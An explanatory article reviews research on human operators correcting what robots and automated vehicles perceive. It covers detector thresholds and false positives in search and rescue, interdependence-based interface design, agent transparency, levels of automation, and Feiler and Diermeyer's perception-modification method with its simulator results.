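# Human correction of what robots perceive in human-robot teams

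## What does it mean to correct what a robot sees?

A person corrects a robot's perception by changing its software's description of its surroundings. Search robots, drones and automated vehicles have software that turns readings from cameras and other sensors into a perception output, which is either a set of detected objects with labels and positions or a map of free and occupied space. An operator, who supervises or assists the robot through an interface, often from far away, watches this output on a screen. Some interfaces only display the output, while others let the operator edit it. Researchers disagree about whether operators should be able to edit it. Few experiments test robot operators directly, so much of the evidence comes from related work on image labelling, remote assistance for automated vehicles and search-and-rescue trials.

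*DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the final of a contest run by the US defence research agency, in which the organisers simulated a tornado over an open-air market and spread 54 casualties through collapsed buildings, cars and open ground. Suppose that a robot in such a place mistakes a coat beside a stall for a casualty and fails to report a person lying half under a tarpaulin two metres away. The coat is a false positive, a detection of something that is not there or does not matter. The person is a miss, or false negative. An operator with an editable interface could relabel the coat as clothing and add a marker where the person lies. With a display-only interface, the operator would have to remember both facts or pass them on by radio.

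Both errors are common. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, ran four detectors on 4,400 forest images with no people in them, nearly all with clothes, bags or other belongings on the ground. One detector, given only the query "person", made 3,977 false detections, 2,936 of them on the belongings. The researchers had deliberately placed the belongings there, so the count would be lower in a real forest. Manzini and Murphy (2023), in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, applied a detector to drone imagery from a real search, for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker who disappeared in Japan in April 2023. It labelled rocks and tree limbs as people and missed members of the search team. The same detector had found 84.0% of the people in a standard set of mountain images, according to Venkat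 and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*.

### From sensor to action

Most research vehicles and robots process data in a chain called sense-plan-act. *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle* (Feiler and Diermeyer, 2021) describes this chain for cars, and search robots work in much the same way.

Cameras produce images, and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, produces a cloud of points. A detector, usually a neural network, draws boxes on each image and gives every box a label and a confidence score. Each detection marks only a patch of one image, so the software must then work out where the object is in the world, and whether ten boxes in ten successive frames are ten objects or one. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes how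 Team MARBLE did this in the 2021 final of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, an underground search contest. Cameras recognised the object, lidar supplied its distance, and a weighted median filter merged repeated sightings into one report. This stage produces an object list, which holds positions and labels and, for vehicles, sizes and speeds.

Alongside the object list, the software keeps an occupancy grid, a map divided into cells, each with a probability *p* that something fills it. Many systems, including MARBLE's, store the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because they can then add the evidence from independent readings. A cell starts at *p* = 0.5, which is a log-odds of zero. Two readings that would each have moved it to 0.7 alone add about 0.85 each, and the total of 1.69 corresponds to *p* ≈ 0.84. A basic grid doesn't label what fills a cell, so it represents a wall and a coat the same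 way.

The planner uses the object list and the grid to look for a path, and a controller turns the path into speed and steering. A phantom object in either the list or the grid can therefore stop a vehicle on an empty road. People also read the perception output, and an edit may reach them without reaching the planner. MARBLE's operator could correct the report to DARPA's judges by changing an object's class and position before sending it to the scoring server. Perception modification, the form of remote assistance that Feiler and Diermeyer propose, instead changes what the planner receives while the vehicle keeps driving itself.

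Correcting what a robot sees requires a perception output that a person can edit. Some automated vehicles use a single end-to-end network that turns camera images into driving commands, which generally leaves an operator no point at which to delete a falsely detected car.

### Confidence scores and the threshold

A detector produces many more boxes than anyone wants to see. Engineers set a threshold and discard every box that scores below it.

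The score need not behave like a probability, even though it looks like one. In the field tests of *SAFARI* (2026), a robotic inspection system, even clearly visible and well-lit objects scored below 0.6, and the developers set the threshold at 0.12. Their mapping software partly compensated by accumulating repeated weak detections of the same spot. In a collapsed building, it still marked a human at a spot where there was only rubble.

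Imagine ten people in a search area and a detector that returns twenty boxes, nine of them on people and eleven on coats, rocks and shadows. The scores overlap, since some coats look more like a person than some people do. With invented but plausible scores, three thresholds give:

| Threshold | People found | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 1 | 11 |

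Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.2 lets the detector find four more people but adds ten false alarms. The detector never draws a box around the tenth person, so changing the threshold can't help it find that person.

Measured trade-offs have the same shape, but their slopes differ a good deal. Venkat and Anjali tested a standard detector on images from 15 mountain locations not used in its training. It found 45.1% of people at 0.87 false detections per image and 53.1% at 1.68, so finding eight more people in every hundred nearly doubled the false alarms. The researchers had aimed for 0.5 and 1.0 false detections per image, and the detector overshot both targets, so a team cannot predict its future false alarms from the threshold setting. The slope was far steeper in *Moving Like a Human* (2026), a study of drone tracking, where raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 cut false positives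 on footage without people from 0.34 to 0.012 per frame.

Changing a detector's threshold does not always help it find more people. *AegisBench* (2026) tested three person detectors on search images under simulated disaster conditions, and in low light none of them found anyone at any threshold.

Designers who worry most about missed objects set the detection threshold low. Feiler and Diermeyer argue that a car can crash if it overlooks an object, so false positives will persist and will sometimes stop the car when nothing is in its way. In search, Team CSIRO Data61, another entrant in the Subterranean Challenge, also accepted a high rate of false alarms and had its operator review every detection before submission, according to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022). To keep several robots from overwhelming the operator, the team added onboard software that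 tracked objects and reduced the number of reports. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a design with two thresholds. Above the higher one, the drone stops and waits for the operator's verdict. Between the two, it scans further around the suspect object and sends an alert that expires if the operator has no time for it. In all of these designs, someone has to review the extra detections that a low threshold lets through, so setting it is partly a staffing decision.

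### Six corrections

Interfaces vary in what they allow, but the possible edits to a single item come down to six.

| Correction | What the operator does | In the market |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Accepts a report as right | Approves a report of a casualty in a car |
| Reject | Dismisses a report that awaits a decision | Dismisses the report of a casualty by the stall |
| Relabel | Keeps the object and its position, changes its class | Turns "casualty" into "clothing" |
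| Move | Changes the position | Shifts a marker to the correct side of a wall |
| Delete | Removes an item already in the object list or on the map | Takes the coat off a map that rescuers are using |
| Add | Creates an item for something the robot missed | Marks the person under the tarpaulin |

The choice among these corrections matters even when a robot has mistaken a single coat for a casualty. Rejecting the report removes the false casualty but also the record that a coat is there, whereas relabelling it keeps that record. The coat's location is useful in a search for a missing hiker because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a belonging directs the search to the area around it.

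Team CERBERUS used several of these edits in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. *CERBERUS* (2022) covers the team's earlier rounds and describes an interface with a right-click menu for reporting, modifying and deleting objects. In the final, described in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), the operator could accept a report, reject it or change its class. For three objects, the operator submitted refined positions from the team's map-optimisation software. The operator also spotted one object in the video and added it by clicking on the image.

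Biggie and colleagues give the fullest count of corrections. MARBLE scored 18 of the 40 objects on the course. Eleven came from unchanged robot reports, two scored after the operator moved their reported locations, and the operator added five from the video. The robots' cameras also generated 21 reports that the operator had to sort. Six were good and new, five were repeats, and ten were false positives. These numbers come from one hour with one well-rehearsed operator. They show that corrections can decide a result, but they are weak evidence of how often that would happen elsewhere.

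Some corrections have to last, because a robot that keeps looking may attach the old label again a second later. The system in *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), a study of robots that learn new objects from videos of people, therefore lets the operator "lock" a label to an object or have the robot forget all its detections of that object. The field has no settled name for correcting what a robot perceives. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a dissertation-length account, uses the term "authorable perception".

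An operator who corrects what a vehicle perceives, for example by deleting a phantom obstacle, leaves the driving to the vehicle. Under direct control, the operator instead sets speed, steering angle and gear over a delayed video link, and has to prevent accidents for as long as the vehicle moves. MARBLE's operator took over the driving five times after launch, for 217 seconds on average, and one stretch through fog lasted almost ten minutes.

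Changing a robot's plan is closer to correcting its perception, and more easily confused with it. In *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (2025), a robot photographs a piece of meat and proposes a cut, which a worker can reject or redraw. Shadows and reflections may have misled the image processing, but the worker corrects only the cut. Feiler and Diermeyer object to this approach for cars. A planner usually searches all the free space, so if it finds no path when a drivable one exists, the fault is probably in perception. Giving the vehicle a path doesn't correct the false obstacle it perceived.

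Labelling data for retraining changes the detector for later missions. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) likewise separates recovery from an error during a task from long-term improvement of the system. One click can serve both purposes if the software stores it, but the person under the tarpaulin needs the error corrected during the mission. Retraining also does not reliably remove the error that prompted it. After Kim and colleagues retrained their detector on labelled forest images, its false detections of people rose from 3,977 to about 5,170 when they asked for "person" alone, but fell from 1,467 to about 300 when they also named clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags. An operator can reword the request mid-mission, but this alters every detection that follows, so it works more like changing a threshold than correcting one item.

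### Terms for the human side

Arguments about correction turn on what it does to the operator, and the terms for that are easy to blur.

Mica Endsley's 1988 definition of *situation awareness* has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (Senaratne, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviews the ways to measure it. In the best-known test, researchers freeze a simulation at random moments and question the operator about it. In the main alternative, operators rate their own awareness afterwards, which relies on memory.

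*Trust* is the operator's expectation that the system will do its part when the outcome is uncertain, and researchers mostly measure it with rating scales. *Reliance* is how far a person acts on the system's output, regardless of how much they say they trust it. Experimenters measure it by behaviour, such as the share of detections an operator accepts. An operator who has little trust in a detector may still accept its reports because there is no time to check them.

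*Calibrated trust* matches the system's reliability. To measure it, researchers compare trust ratings or acceptance rates with the system's actual accuracy, ideally case by case. An operator who approved all 21 of MARBLE's camera reports would have sent ten false objects to the judges, and one who ignored them all would have discarded six good ones. Matsumoto and Riek (2022) warn in *Shared Control in Human Robot Teaming* that more information from the robot can make people overtrust it, become complacent, or feel overwhelmed.

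*Workload* is the effort a task requires relative to what the person doing it can give. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on six kinds of demand and strain, such as time pressure and frustration. Some experimenters add a second task and measure how much performance on it drops.

### The dispute

One argument for letting operators edit detections is that detectors make errors an operator can often spot at a glance. If the interface offers observability (a view of the robot's state) without directability (a means to influence it), the operator can't use that knowledge to correct the robot. Seven of MARBLE's 18 points depended on an operator's edit. Supporters also expect editing to help operators stay attentive, since judging detections gives them a reason to keep looking at the scene, and their attention may drift if they only watch.

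Sceptics can cite the same hour underground. The robots passed six objects without reporting them. Three of these appeared on the operator's screen, but the operator was busy with other work and missed them too. One of the team's false submissions was the operator's own mistake. A wrong submission does little harm in a contest, but an operator who tells a car to ignore a real obstacle could cause a collision. Operators also have limited attention. Senaratne and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had repeatedly worked with robots. They treat excess awareness as a fault in itself because it overloads the operator, and they note that many aids meant to raise awareness also raise mental load.

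Correcting what a robot sees also raises the question of who is responsible for the result. Feiler and Diermeyer make the operator responsible only for the area he or she has marked as drivable, while the vehicle handles everything else. They would also cap the vehicle's speed so that the operator has time to withdraw the mark. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) doubts that responsibility stays where designers put it. Longo argues that unless an organisation explicitly assigns responsibility by role, the operator nearest the system tends to be blamed, becoming a "moral crumple zone". Feiler and Diermeyer tested their concept in a simulator and Longo reviewed the literature, so neither study measured who is blamed after a real accident.

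## What must the interface show, and what must it let the operator change?

To let an operator relabel a coat that the robot has reported as a casualty, the interface must show enough for the operator to recognise the coat and provide a control that changes the label in the robot's software. Designers can work out both requirements from the task before they draw any screens. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives a detailed method for doing this. Johnson and colleagues used it to build their interface for the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a DARPA contest in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot.

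### Starting from interdependence

Johnson and colleagues argue that traditional methods leave out the work people and machines do jointly. These methods break a task into parts and assign each part to the person or the machine. Designers often describe the result as a level of automation, a point on a scale from full manual control to full autonomy. In the market, however, the robot's camera picks up a shape by the stall, the operator recognises it as a coat, and the robot uses that knowledge to plan its route. A designer who assigned "perception" to one of them still wouldn't know what to put on the screen.

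Their alternative starts from *capacity*, the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources needed to do an activity competently alone. A robot or person who lacks part of that capacity is dependent. *Interdependence* is the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage dependencies in a joint activity. A dependency is hard if the job can't go ahead without help. The contest robot could not recognise a hose, so the operator had to tell it where the hose was. A dependency is soft if the robot could manage alone but help makes the team faster or more reliable. Most corrections of perception address soft dependencies. A robot that has mistaken a coat for a casualty can still search, though less well, so a designer who provides only for hard dependencies will leave out a way to correct the mistake.

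Help also creates new needs. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a guide dog makes up for a blind person's missing sight, but the person now needs a way to control where the dog leads. Similarly, an operator who relies on a robot's detections needs a way to deal with the wrong ones.

From these relationships the designer derives three kinds of requirement:

- **Observability** means making the relevant parts of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, task and environment, visible to others. The others must also be able to interpret what they see.
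- **Predictability** means acting in a way that others can reasonably rely on when they plan their own actions.
- **Directability** means being able to direct the behaviour of others and to be directed by them. It covers commands, but also suggestions and warnings.

All three requirements apply in both directions, so a robot may need to observe the operator too. Johnson and colleagues want only as much of each as the chosen relationships need. *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity* treats the same three requirements as ways to maintain "common ground", the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions behind joint action. If a robot marks a coat as a casualty, common ground is lost once the operator recognises the coat, and correcting the marker restores it.

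### Interdependence analysis, step by step

The designer begins with an ordinary task analysis, which breaks the job into subtasks, and lists the capacities each subtask needs, such as sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting. The designer then considers the possible teams, each with one performer, who does the work, and one or more supporters. The analysis is repeated with a different performer.

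The designer then gives everyone a colour for every capacity. The colours have different meanings for performers and supporters:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Can make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Can make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Provides help the performer cannot do without |
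| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help |

In the table, a performer marked any colour but green has a weakness, which a supporter marked any colour but red may be able to remedy. The designer chooses which of these relationships to support and, for each one, writes down who must observe what, who must be able to predict what, and who must be able to direct whom. After building something to meet these requirements, the designer checks the table again, because a new feature can remove a relationship that another part of the task relied on.

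Suppose that a collapsed awning lies across an aisle of the market and a wheeled robot has to decide whether it is an obstacle. Johnson and colleagues analyse a very similar case, taken from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis on remotely driven robots. Fong's robot could avoid obstacles alone but couldn't always tell whether one was passable. With plausible ratings for the awning, the analysis looks like this:

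| Capacity | Robot performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense the awning | Green | Red | Red | Orange |
| Decide whether it is an obstacle | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |

When the robot does the task, its camera and lidar detect the awning, and the remote operator has no separate view of it. The operator can still help with the decision, which the robot makes unreliably. The interface therefore has to meet three requirements. The robot must send a picture, because the operator can't interpret an object without seeing it (observability). It must reliably notify the operator before it proceeds, so that the operator doesn't have to watch it constantly (predictability). The operator's answer must change what the robot does (directability). Fong met all three with a handheld computer that displayed an image and a yes-or-no question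 whenever the robot was uncertain about an obstacle. The answer determined the robot's next move.

The robot's software has to do some of the resulting work. It must estimate its own uncertainty, or it will never send the question. It must also keep the robot somewhere safe while it waits for the answer, and then link that answer to the awning so that it doesn't ask again when the next camera frame arrives.

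Under this arrangement, the operator sees no question when the software is confidently wrong or has detected nothing. A designer who doubts the green rating for sensing should therefore give the operator a live view and a control that works without a prompt from the robot.

With the roles reversed, the operator decides and the robot supports. The operator is somewhere else and can't sense anything there unaided, so the robot must supply pictures. The operator's rating for the decision is also yellow, because the operator may recognise an awning at once but misjudge its height on a flat screen. The robot can help by measuring the height and the gap with lidar, and the interface should show those figures on the image.

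The robot in turn has to observe the operator's judgment in a form its software can use. A mark tied to a position on the map would work, but a spoken remark might not. For predictability, the robot must be programmed to stop at a set distance and wait for the mark, and the operator must know that it will. For directability, if the operator marks the aisle as open but the measured gap is narrower than the robot, the software should warn the operator before the robot moves.

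A designer can support both arrangements. Johnson and colleagues supported both for placing the simulated robot's hand, because neither the robot nor the operator was fully reliable at it.

The ratings are the designer's judgement, and they can be wrong. Team MARBLE's operator overlooked objects on the screen while busy with other work, though a designer could easily rate an operator green for recognising objects on video. Capacity includes time, so the rating should reflect what an operator can do in the middle of a mission, with several robots to manage.

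### The three requirements in perception terms

For each detected object, the interface should at least show the raw image beside the label. An operator can't check the label "casualty" on its own, but the cropped image may show immediately that the object is only a coat. The interface should also show when the image was taken, because a person may have moved since the robot passed.

Confidence is harder to display honestly, because the operator may take a detector's score for a probability if the interface prints it as a percentage. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, reviewed research on displaying uncertainty. They suggest considering ranges instead, because people find single probabilities confusing, and using graphics to help people compare uncertain items. They also warn that the literature is "anything but clear" about the best display.

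The interface needs a separate map layer showing where the camera has had a close enough view to detect a person. Designers can easily forget this layer, but without it, an empty patch of map may mean that nobody is there or that no camera has covered the area. The occupancy grid can't distinguish the two, because the lidar can firmly establish that a cell is free even if the camera never covered it. An operator could therefore correct every marker on the map and still not know in which aisles the robot may have missed someone.

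The operator should be able to predict the effects of an edit as well as the robot's behavior. An operator who is about to delete a phantom obstacle should first see the new route. Johnson and colleagues built a preview of this kind for the robot's arms. Before the real arm moved, the operator dragged a virtual arm into position, and it turned green if the real arm could reach that pose and red if it could not.

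Directability requires that the operator can change each item and undo the change, so the software must keep the original detection and its image after a deletion. A slower, more basic control is also useful for unusual cases. The contest operator used the virtual arms for 99% of arm commands and set individual joints for the rest. Without those joint commands, the team would have failed three of its five hose runs, so rare use alone is a poor reason to remove a control.

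A virtual hose in the same interface met several of these requirements. The operator placed it over the real hose in the video and the 3D model, and the software used it to decide where the robot should stand and to plan its footsteps. As errors built up in the robot's estimate of its own position, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one, so the operator could see the error and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back. The operator made 34 such adjustments after first placing the hose.

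The team came first of 26, with 52 points out of 60 against 39 for the runner-up. This is only modest evidence for the method, because the teams also differed in their walking software and much else, and nobody ran the same robot without the virtual hose. Johnson and colleagues also accept that a creative designer could have invented these features without Coactive Design.

### Transparent displays without controls

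Chen and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida, focus mainly on what the operator needs to see. They define transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an intelligent agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Their Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sorts this information into three levels, modelled on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

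Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. In the market, the display would show that the robot has reported a casualty by the stall and is heading there. Level 2 adds the reasoning and constraints behind the action, such as the image that triggered the report and the blocked aisle that rules out a shorter route. Level 3 covers the agent's predictions, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the prediction. The display might show a predicted arrival in two minutes with a third of the battery left.

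Endsley's levels build on one another, but an interface need not provide all three SAT levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an urgent situation the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough. That may work for approving a plan, but leaving out level 2 would be a serious loss for correcting perception, because an operator who sees only the plan and its outcome can reject the trip to the stall without learning that a coat caused it. Chen and colleagues also don't expect transparency always to raise trust, since a display that shows a system is unreliable ought to lower it.

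A display can provide all three levels and still give the operator no way to make corrections, because the robot's software can send data to the screen without accepting any back. To accept a correction, the software must let someone overwrite a stored value, and must then use the new value in whatever depends on it.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a display for a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. The fullest version showed the robot's perception of its surroundings, its interpretation of its human teammates' actions, its main motive, its predictions and its uncertainty. The researchers tested how the display affected awareness, trust and workload, and planned to add controls for human input later, such as one for changing the priority of a constraint. A soldier who saw that the mule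 had misread the squad's actions would need a different control, one for correcting the misreading. The article concludes that the original SAT model may be insufficient for complex military settings, and expands it to include communication from the human to the agent.

Chen and colleagues define transparency in terms of comprehension, but they also cite researchers whose definition includes directability, which covers the power to modify the system's assumptions. A buyer who reads that a robot has a "transparent" interface can't tell from the word which sense the manufacturer means.

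Johnson and colleagues encountered this difference while preparing for the contest. They first recorded a successful sequence for grasping and lifting the hose, and had the robot replay it. The robot could not check its own grasp, and the operator had no chance to check it during the replay. After many failures, they let the operator step through the sequence with a preview of each action. The operator could now spot a bad grasp before it happened, but could only abort and record a new sequence. The third version also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. In each contest run, the team used about ten such scripts and operators made an average of seven corrections. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, but the team recovered from every failure.

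### What MITRE's guide tells designers to ask

Interdependence analysis relies on the designer knowing where the robot and the operator are weak. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) explains how to get this knowledge from the people who do the job. It was written for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The guide groups research findings into ten themes, including observability, predictability, directability and calibrated trust, and supplies questions for interviews of about 90 minutes with at least three to five experts in each role.

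The questions are general, but a designer of search robots can put them to use:

| Theme | What the interviewer asks | What it could settle for a search robot |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | What should the automation tell you as it works, and when has your system confused you? | Whether a label is enough or the operator needs the image |
| Predictability | What must you understand about what might happen next, and how far ahead do you look? | How much of the route to preview after an edit |
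| Calibrated trust | In what conditions does your system usually give unreliable information? | Where to flag detections as doubtful, such as in smoke |
| Directability | When did you have to improvise, and what would you need to know to redirect the machine? | Which reports the operator must be able to change in a hurry |

The team then sorts the answers by theme and turns them into requirements or "user stories", which record who wants what and why. For the false casualty, a user story might read: "As a rescue coordinator, I want to relabel a detected object so that medics do not go to a coat."

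The most relevant answers in the guide came from interviews about military systems. One user wanted to override an automated terrain analysis because a dry creek bed on the route might be impassable after three days of rain. Another request was to mark equipment as unfit for a mission when the user knew of a fault. Both requests would let the user correct the system's description of the world. But the guide's general requirements can lead a designer to overlook such corrections. One directability requirement is about redirecting the automation's tasks. For a robotic telescope, it becomes a control for changing the scan pattern and another for stepping in when the dome starts to close. A designer who stopped there might not think to let the operator correct what the telescope reports.

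McDermott and colleagues also define the terms a little differently from Johnson and colleagues. In their guide, people direct machines, partly because people are ultimately accountable for the result. A robot's warning about a narrow gap would come under a separate theme, "directing attention". The heading matters little as long as the designer includes the warning.

A trial of the guide's evaluation questions on a system that planned missions for several unmanned vehicles shows how the themes depend on one another. Users could set preferences for a plan, and a progress bar showed what the software was working on, but the display didn't explain why the software couldn't meet a preference. So users could change their preferences but didn't know which one to change.

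Experts can describe past trouble well in interviews, but they are guessing when they say what they would want from a machine they have never used. Designers should build those requests into a prototype to find out whether people use the controls correctly.

### The dispute over levels of automation

Levels of automation are attractive at the start of a project, when a designer has no screens to test, because choosing a level settles some large questions, such as whether the robot waits for approval or acts unless someone stops it. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) supports using levels at this conceptual stage, provided that researchers describe how people respond to each one. For example, if operators tended to overlook false positives at a particular level, a designer could rule out that level before building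 anything.

A robot can also have different levels of automation for different functions. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer using their scheme can heavily automate the driving and still have a person approve every casualty report.

Kaber's condition is hard to meet. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that researchers recognised in 1951 that they needed data comparing human and machine performance. In 1985 a reviewer still found methods for dividing work between people and machines difficult to apply, because they depended on large amounts of human performance data calibrated to the specific conditions of each new design. A search robot with a new detector presents the same problem, since results from a cockpit or a control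 room may not carry over to it.

Johnson and Bradshaw's objection would stand even if the data existed. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, they and their colleagues argue that approaches from supervisory control to adjustable autonomy use levels of autonomy both to benchmark the machine and to decide who does what. *Coactive Design* adds that designers then struggle to decide what to adjust and when, because it is hard to predict how a change in one place will affect the rest of the team. In the hose script, for example, automating the grasp transferred work to the robot but also took away the operator's check.

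A level of automation also leaves most of the interface undecided. Two search robots may be at the same level because both wait for approval before reporting a casualty. Yet one shows the image and lets the operator relabel the object or move its marker, while the other has only "accept" and "reject" buttons. Likewise, two driverless cars can share a level on the industry's scale even if only one lets a remote operator delete a phantom obstacle. Johnson and colleagues' analysis is more useful for deciding what the operator should be able to correct.

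But the analysis of the awning has no column for what the robot should do if the operator never answers, which a well-chosen level would specify. Fong's robot made the decision itself when no answer came in time. That may be acceptable for an empty awning, but the robot should wait if someone could be lying underneath.

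## How does a correction reach the robot's decisions?

An operator may see that an awning is harmless, but the robot stays where it is until that judgement reaches its route-planning software. Perception modification, which Feiler and Diermeyer developed for automated vehicles, illustrates every step from the operator's mouse click to the movement of the wheels.

### Clearing a false obstacle

Suppose a driverless car's lidar picks up steam rising from a manhole cover in a narrow street. Feiler and Diermeyer call the steam an indeterminate object, one that the detector has misclassified or barely interpreted. Their other examples include packaging, lost cargo and small branches. A human driver would often carry on, but the car's planner finds no free path, so the car stops and asks a control centre for help.

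In normal driving, the perception output goes straight to the planner. When the operator switches to perception modification, the vehicle inserts an extra software module between the two. The detector keeps detecting the steam, and the module changes only the copy of the output that the planner receives.

The operator sees the camera images, the detected objects, the occupancy grid and the car's current path together in a 3D scene, and clicks on the road to mark the corners of a polygon. The module tags every detection inside the polygon as "ignored", so the planner works with an object list and a grid in which the steam no longer blocks the road.

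The car still doesn't move. In planning mode, the operator sees which detections the edit affects and what path the car would take. The car follows that path only once the operator has confirmed it and switched to driving mode. Feiler (2022), in *Modifizierung der maschinellen Wahrnehmung mittels Teleassistenz*, a doctoral dissertation on the same concept, divides the process into three states:

| State of the marked area | What the planner receives | What the car does |
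|---|---|---|
| In planning | The original perception output | Stands still while the operator draws |
| Under review | The edited output | Stands still while the operator checks the new path |
| Released | The edited output | Drives the new path |

The review can show that an edit was not enough. If the planned path still ends in front of the steam, either the polygon doesn't cover the whole detection or something else is blocking the car.

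### Two records of one obstacle

A false detection in either the object list or the grid is enough to stop a car, so the module has to remove the steam from both. Feiler and Diermeyer found a similar idea in a 2019 Uber patent, in which a car sends data about an indeterminate object to a remote helper. They criticize the patent for dealing only with objects and not explaining how to handle other representations.

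A stored road map can also contain a copy of a false obstacle. Feiler and Diermeyer's software doesn't edit maps, though they think the interface could be extended to do so.

Editing every record is right for steam, which a car can drive through, but not for the coat in the market. The operator wants the coat off the list of casualties, but the occupied cells should stay because a small wheeled robot could still get tangled in it. Perception modification combines the judgement of what an object is with the judgement of whether the robot can drive over it, so an interface for search robots needs to separate the two.

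### Marking an area instead of an object

Feiler considered letting the operator click on the false object and delete it, but rejected this because of tracking errors. Tracking software normally gives each object an identification number so that it can follow the object from one frame to the next. No tracker does this perfectly, and whenever the steam received a new number, the operator would have to delete it again. Deletion would be even harder in the grid, which has no objects to click on, so the operator would have to mark the cells one by one. A polygon fixed to the road avoids both problems.

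A polygon also creates a hazard because it covers everything inside it, including things that arrive after the operator draws it. If a child steps into the marked area, the car may ignore the child as well as the steam. An edit tied to one tracked object would avoid this, because the child would appear as a new object with a new number. The designer has to choose between an edit that may lapse while the obstacle is still there and one that may hide somebody who arrives later. A lapsed edit is the safer failure because it only stops the car, but having to repeat each deletion every few seconds would soon frustrate the operator.

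Feiler accepts the hazard, so the operator is responsible for the marked area and anything that enters it. The operator must also recognise when the method is unsuitable, for example when a parked van hides part of the area from the cameras, and switch to another method such as direct control.

This is why the car's speed is limited. In Feiler's software the default limit is 4 km/h, or about 1.1 metres per second, which the operator can change. If the operator needs 1.5 seconds to notice the child and press a key, and video and command delays add 0.2 seconds, the car travels 1.9 metres before it starts to brake. At 30 km/h it would travel 14 metres, which is probably longer than the marked area.

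The operator can press the Delete key to withdraw the edit, which makes the detections count again, or the Escape key to trigger emergency braking. Otherwise, the edit lasts until the car has driven over the detection. This procedure depends on the operator watching the marked area, and the software does not check whether the operator was right to clear it.

### What the simulations tested

Feiler and Diermeyer tried the method in a driving simulator, where they could insert false detections at will. They ran five kinds of case:

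1. A false object in the object list, with a correct grid.
2. False occupied cells in the grid, with a correct object list.
3. A false detection in both.
4. False cells in the grid one metre in front of a real object that the object list reported correctly.
5. A correct detection and nothing false.

The operator got the car moving after every unnecessary stop and recognised the justified stops. The fourth case is the most demanding because a carelessly drawn polygon would clear the real object along with the false cells.

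These tests established little more than that the method is feasible. The simulated planner drew a straight line ahead and slowed down if anything was in the way, but it couldn't steer around an obstacle. A full planner could respond to an edited scene in more ways, some of which might surprise the operator, such as swerving into the cleared area to get past something else. The tests also left out the mobile network, over which the object list and the grid would have to travel twice. Feiler and Diermeyer estimate that this would add at least 45 to 59 milliseconds. The car's own control loop would not have to wait for the network, but the operator would see everything slightly late. Feiler and Diermeyer expected the method to be less work than direct control but did not measure workload.

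Feiler did so later, in a simulator study with 34 people who had each completed two training sessions. Each participant handled the same twelve stoppages twice, once using perception modification and once using direct control. In some, the car had stopped for something harmless (newspapers, cans, leaves or a manhole cover) or for nothing at all. In others, a rubbish bag, a parcel, a canister or a row of cones blocked the car's way.

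With each method, participants freed the car in 262 of the 272 cases where it could safely go on. In three of the ten failures with perception modification, they had meant to release the car but made a mistake with the controls. Solved cases took an average of 28.3 seconds with perception modification and 33.2 seconds with direct control. Most of the time was saved at the end, because participants using perception modification could disconnect as soon as the car had passed the cleared area, while it was still moving. A person who has been steering has to stop the car before handing it back. Participants also rated perception modification less demanding, at 21 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 28 for direct control.

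Errors in the other direction, where participants cleared a real obstacle, matter more. In the 136 cases per method where the car should have stayed put, participants made two such errors with perception modification, clearing the rubbish bag and the parcel, and none with direct control. This difference is too small to show that one method is more dangerous, because the true error rate could be about 2% even for a method with no errors in 136 attempts. But the two errors do show that trained people with no time pressure and no other tasks will sometimes clear a real obstacle, and that the software will carry out the order.

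The participants' job was also easier than a real control-room operator's because every request concerned a detected obstacle. They never had to work out whether perception was the problem.

### Which stoppages an edit can resolve

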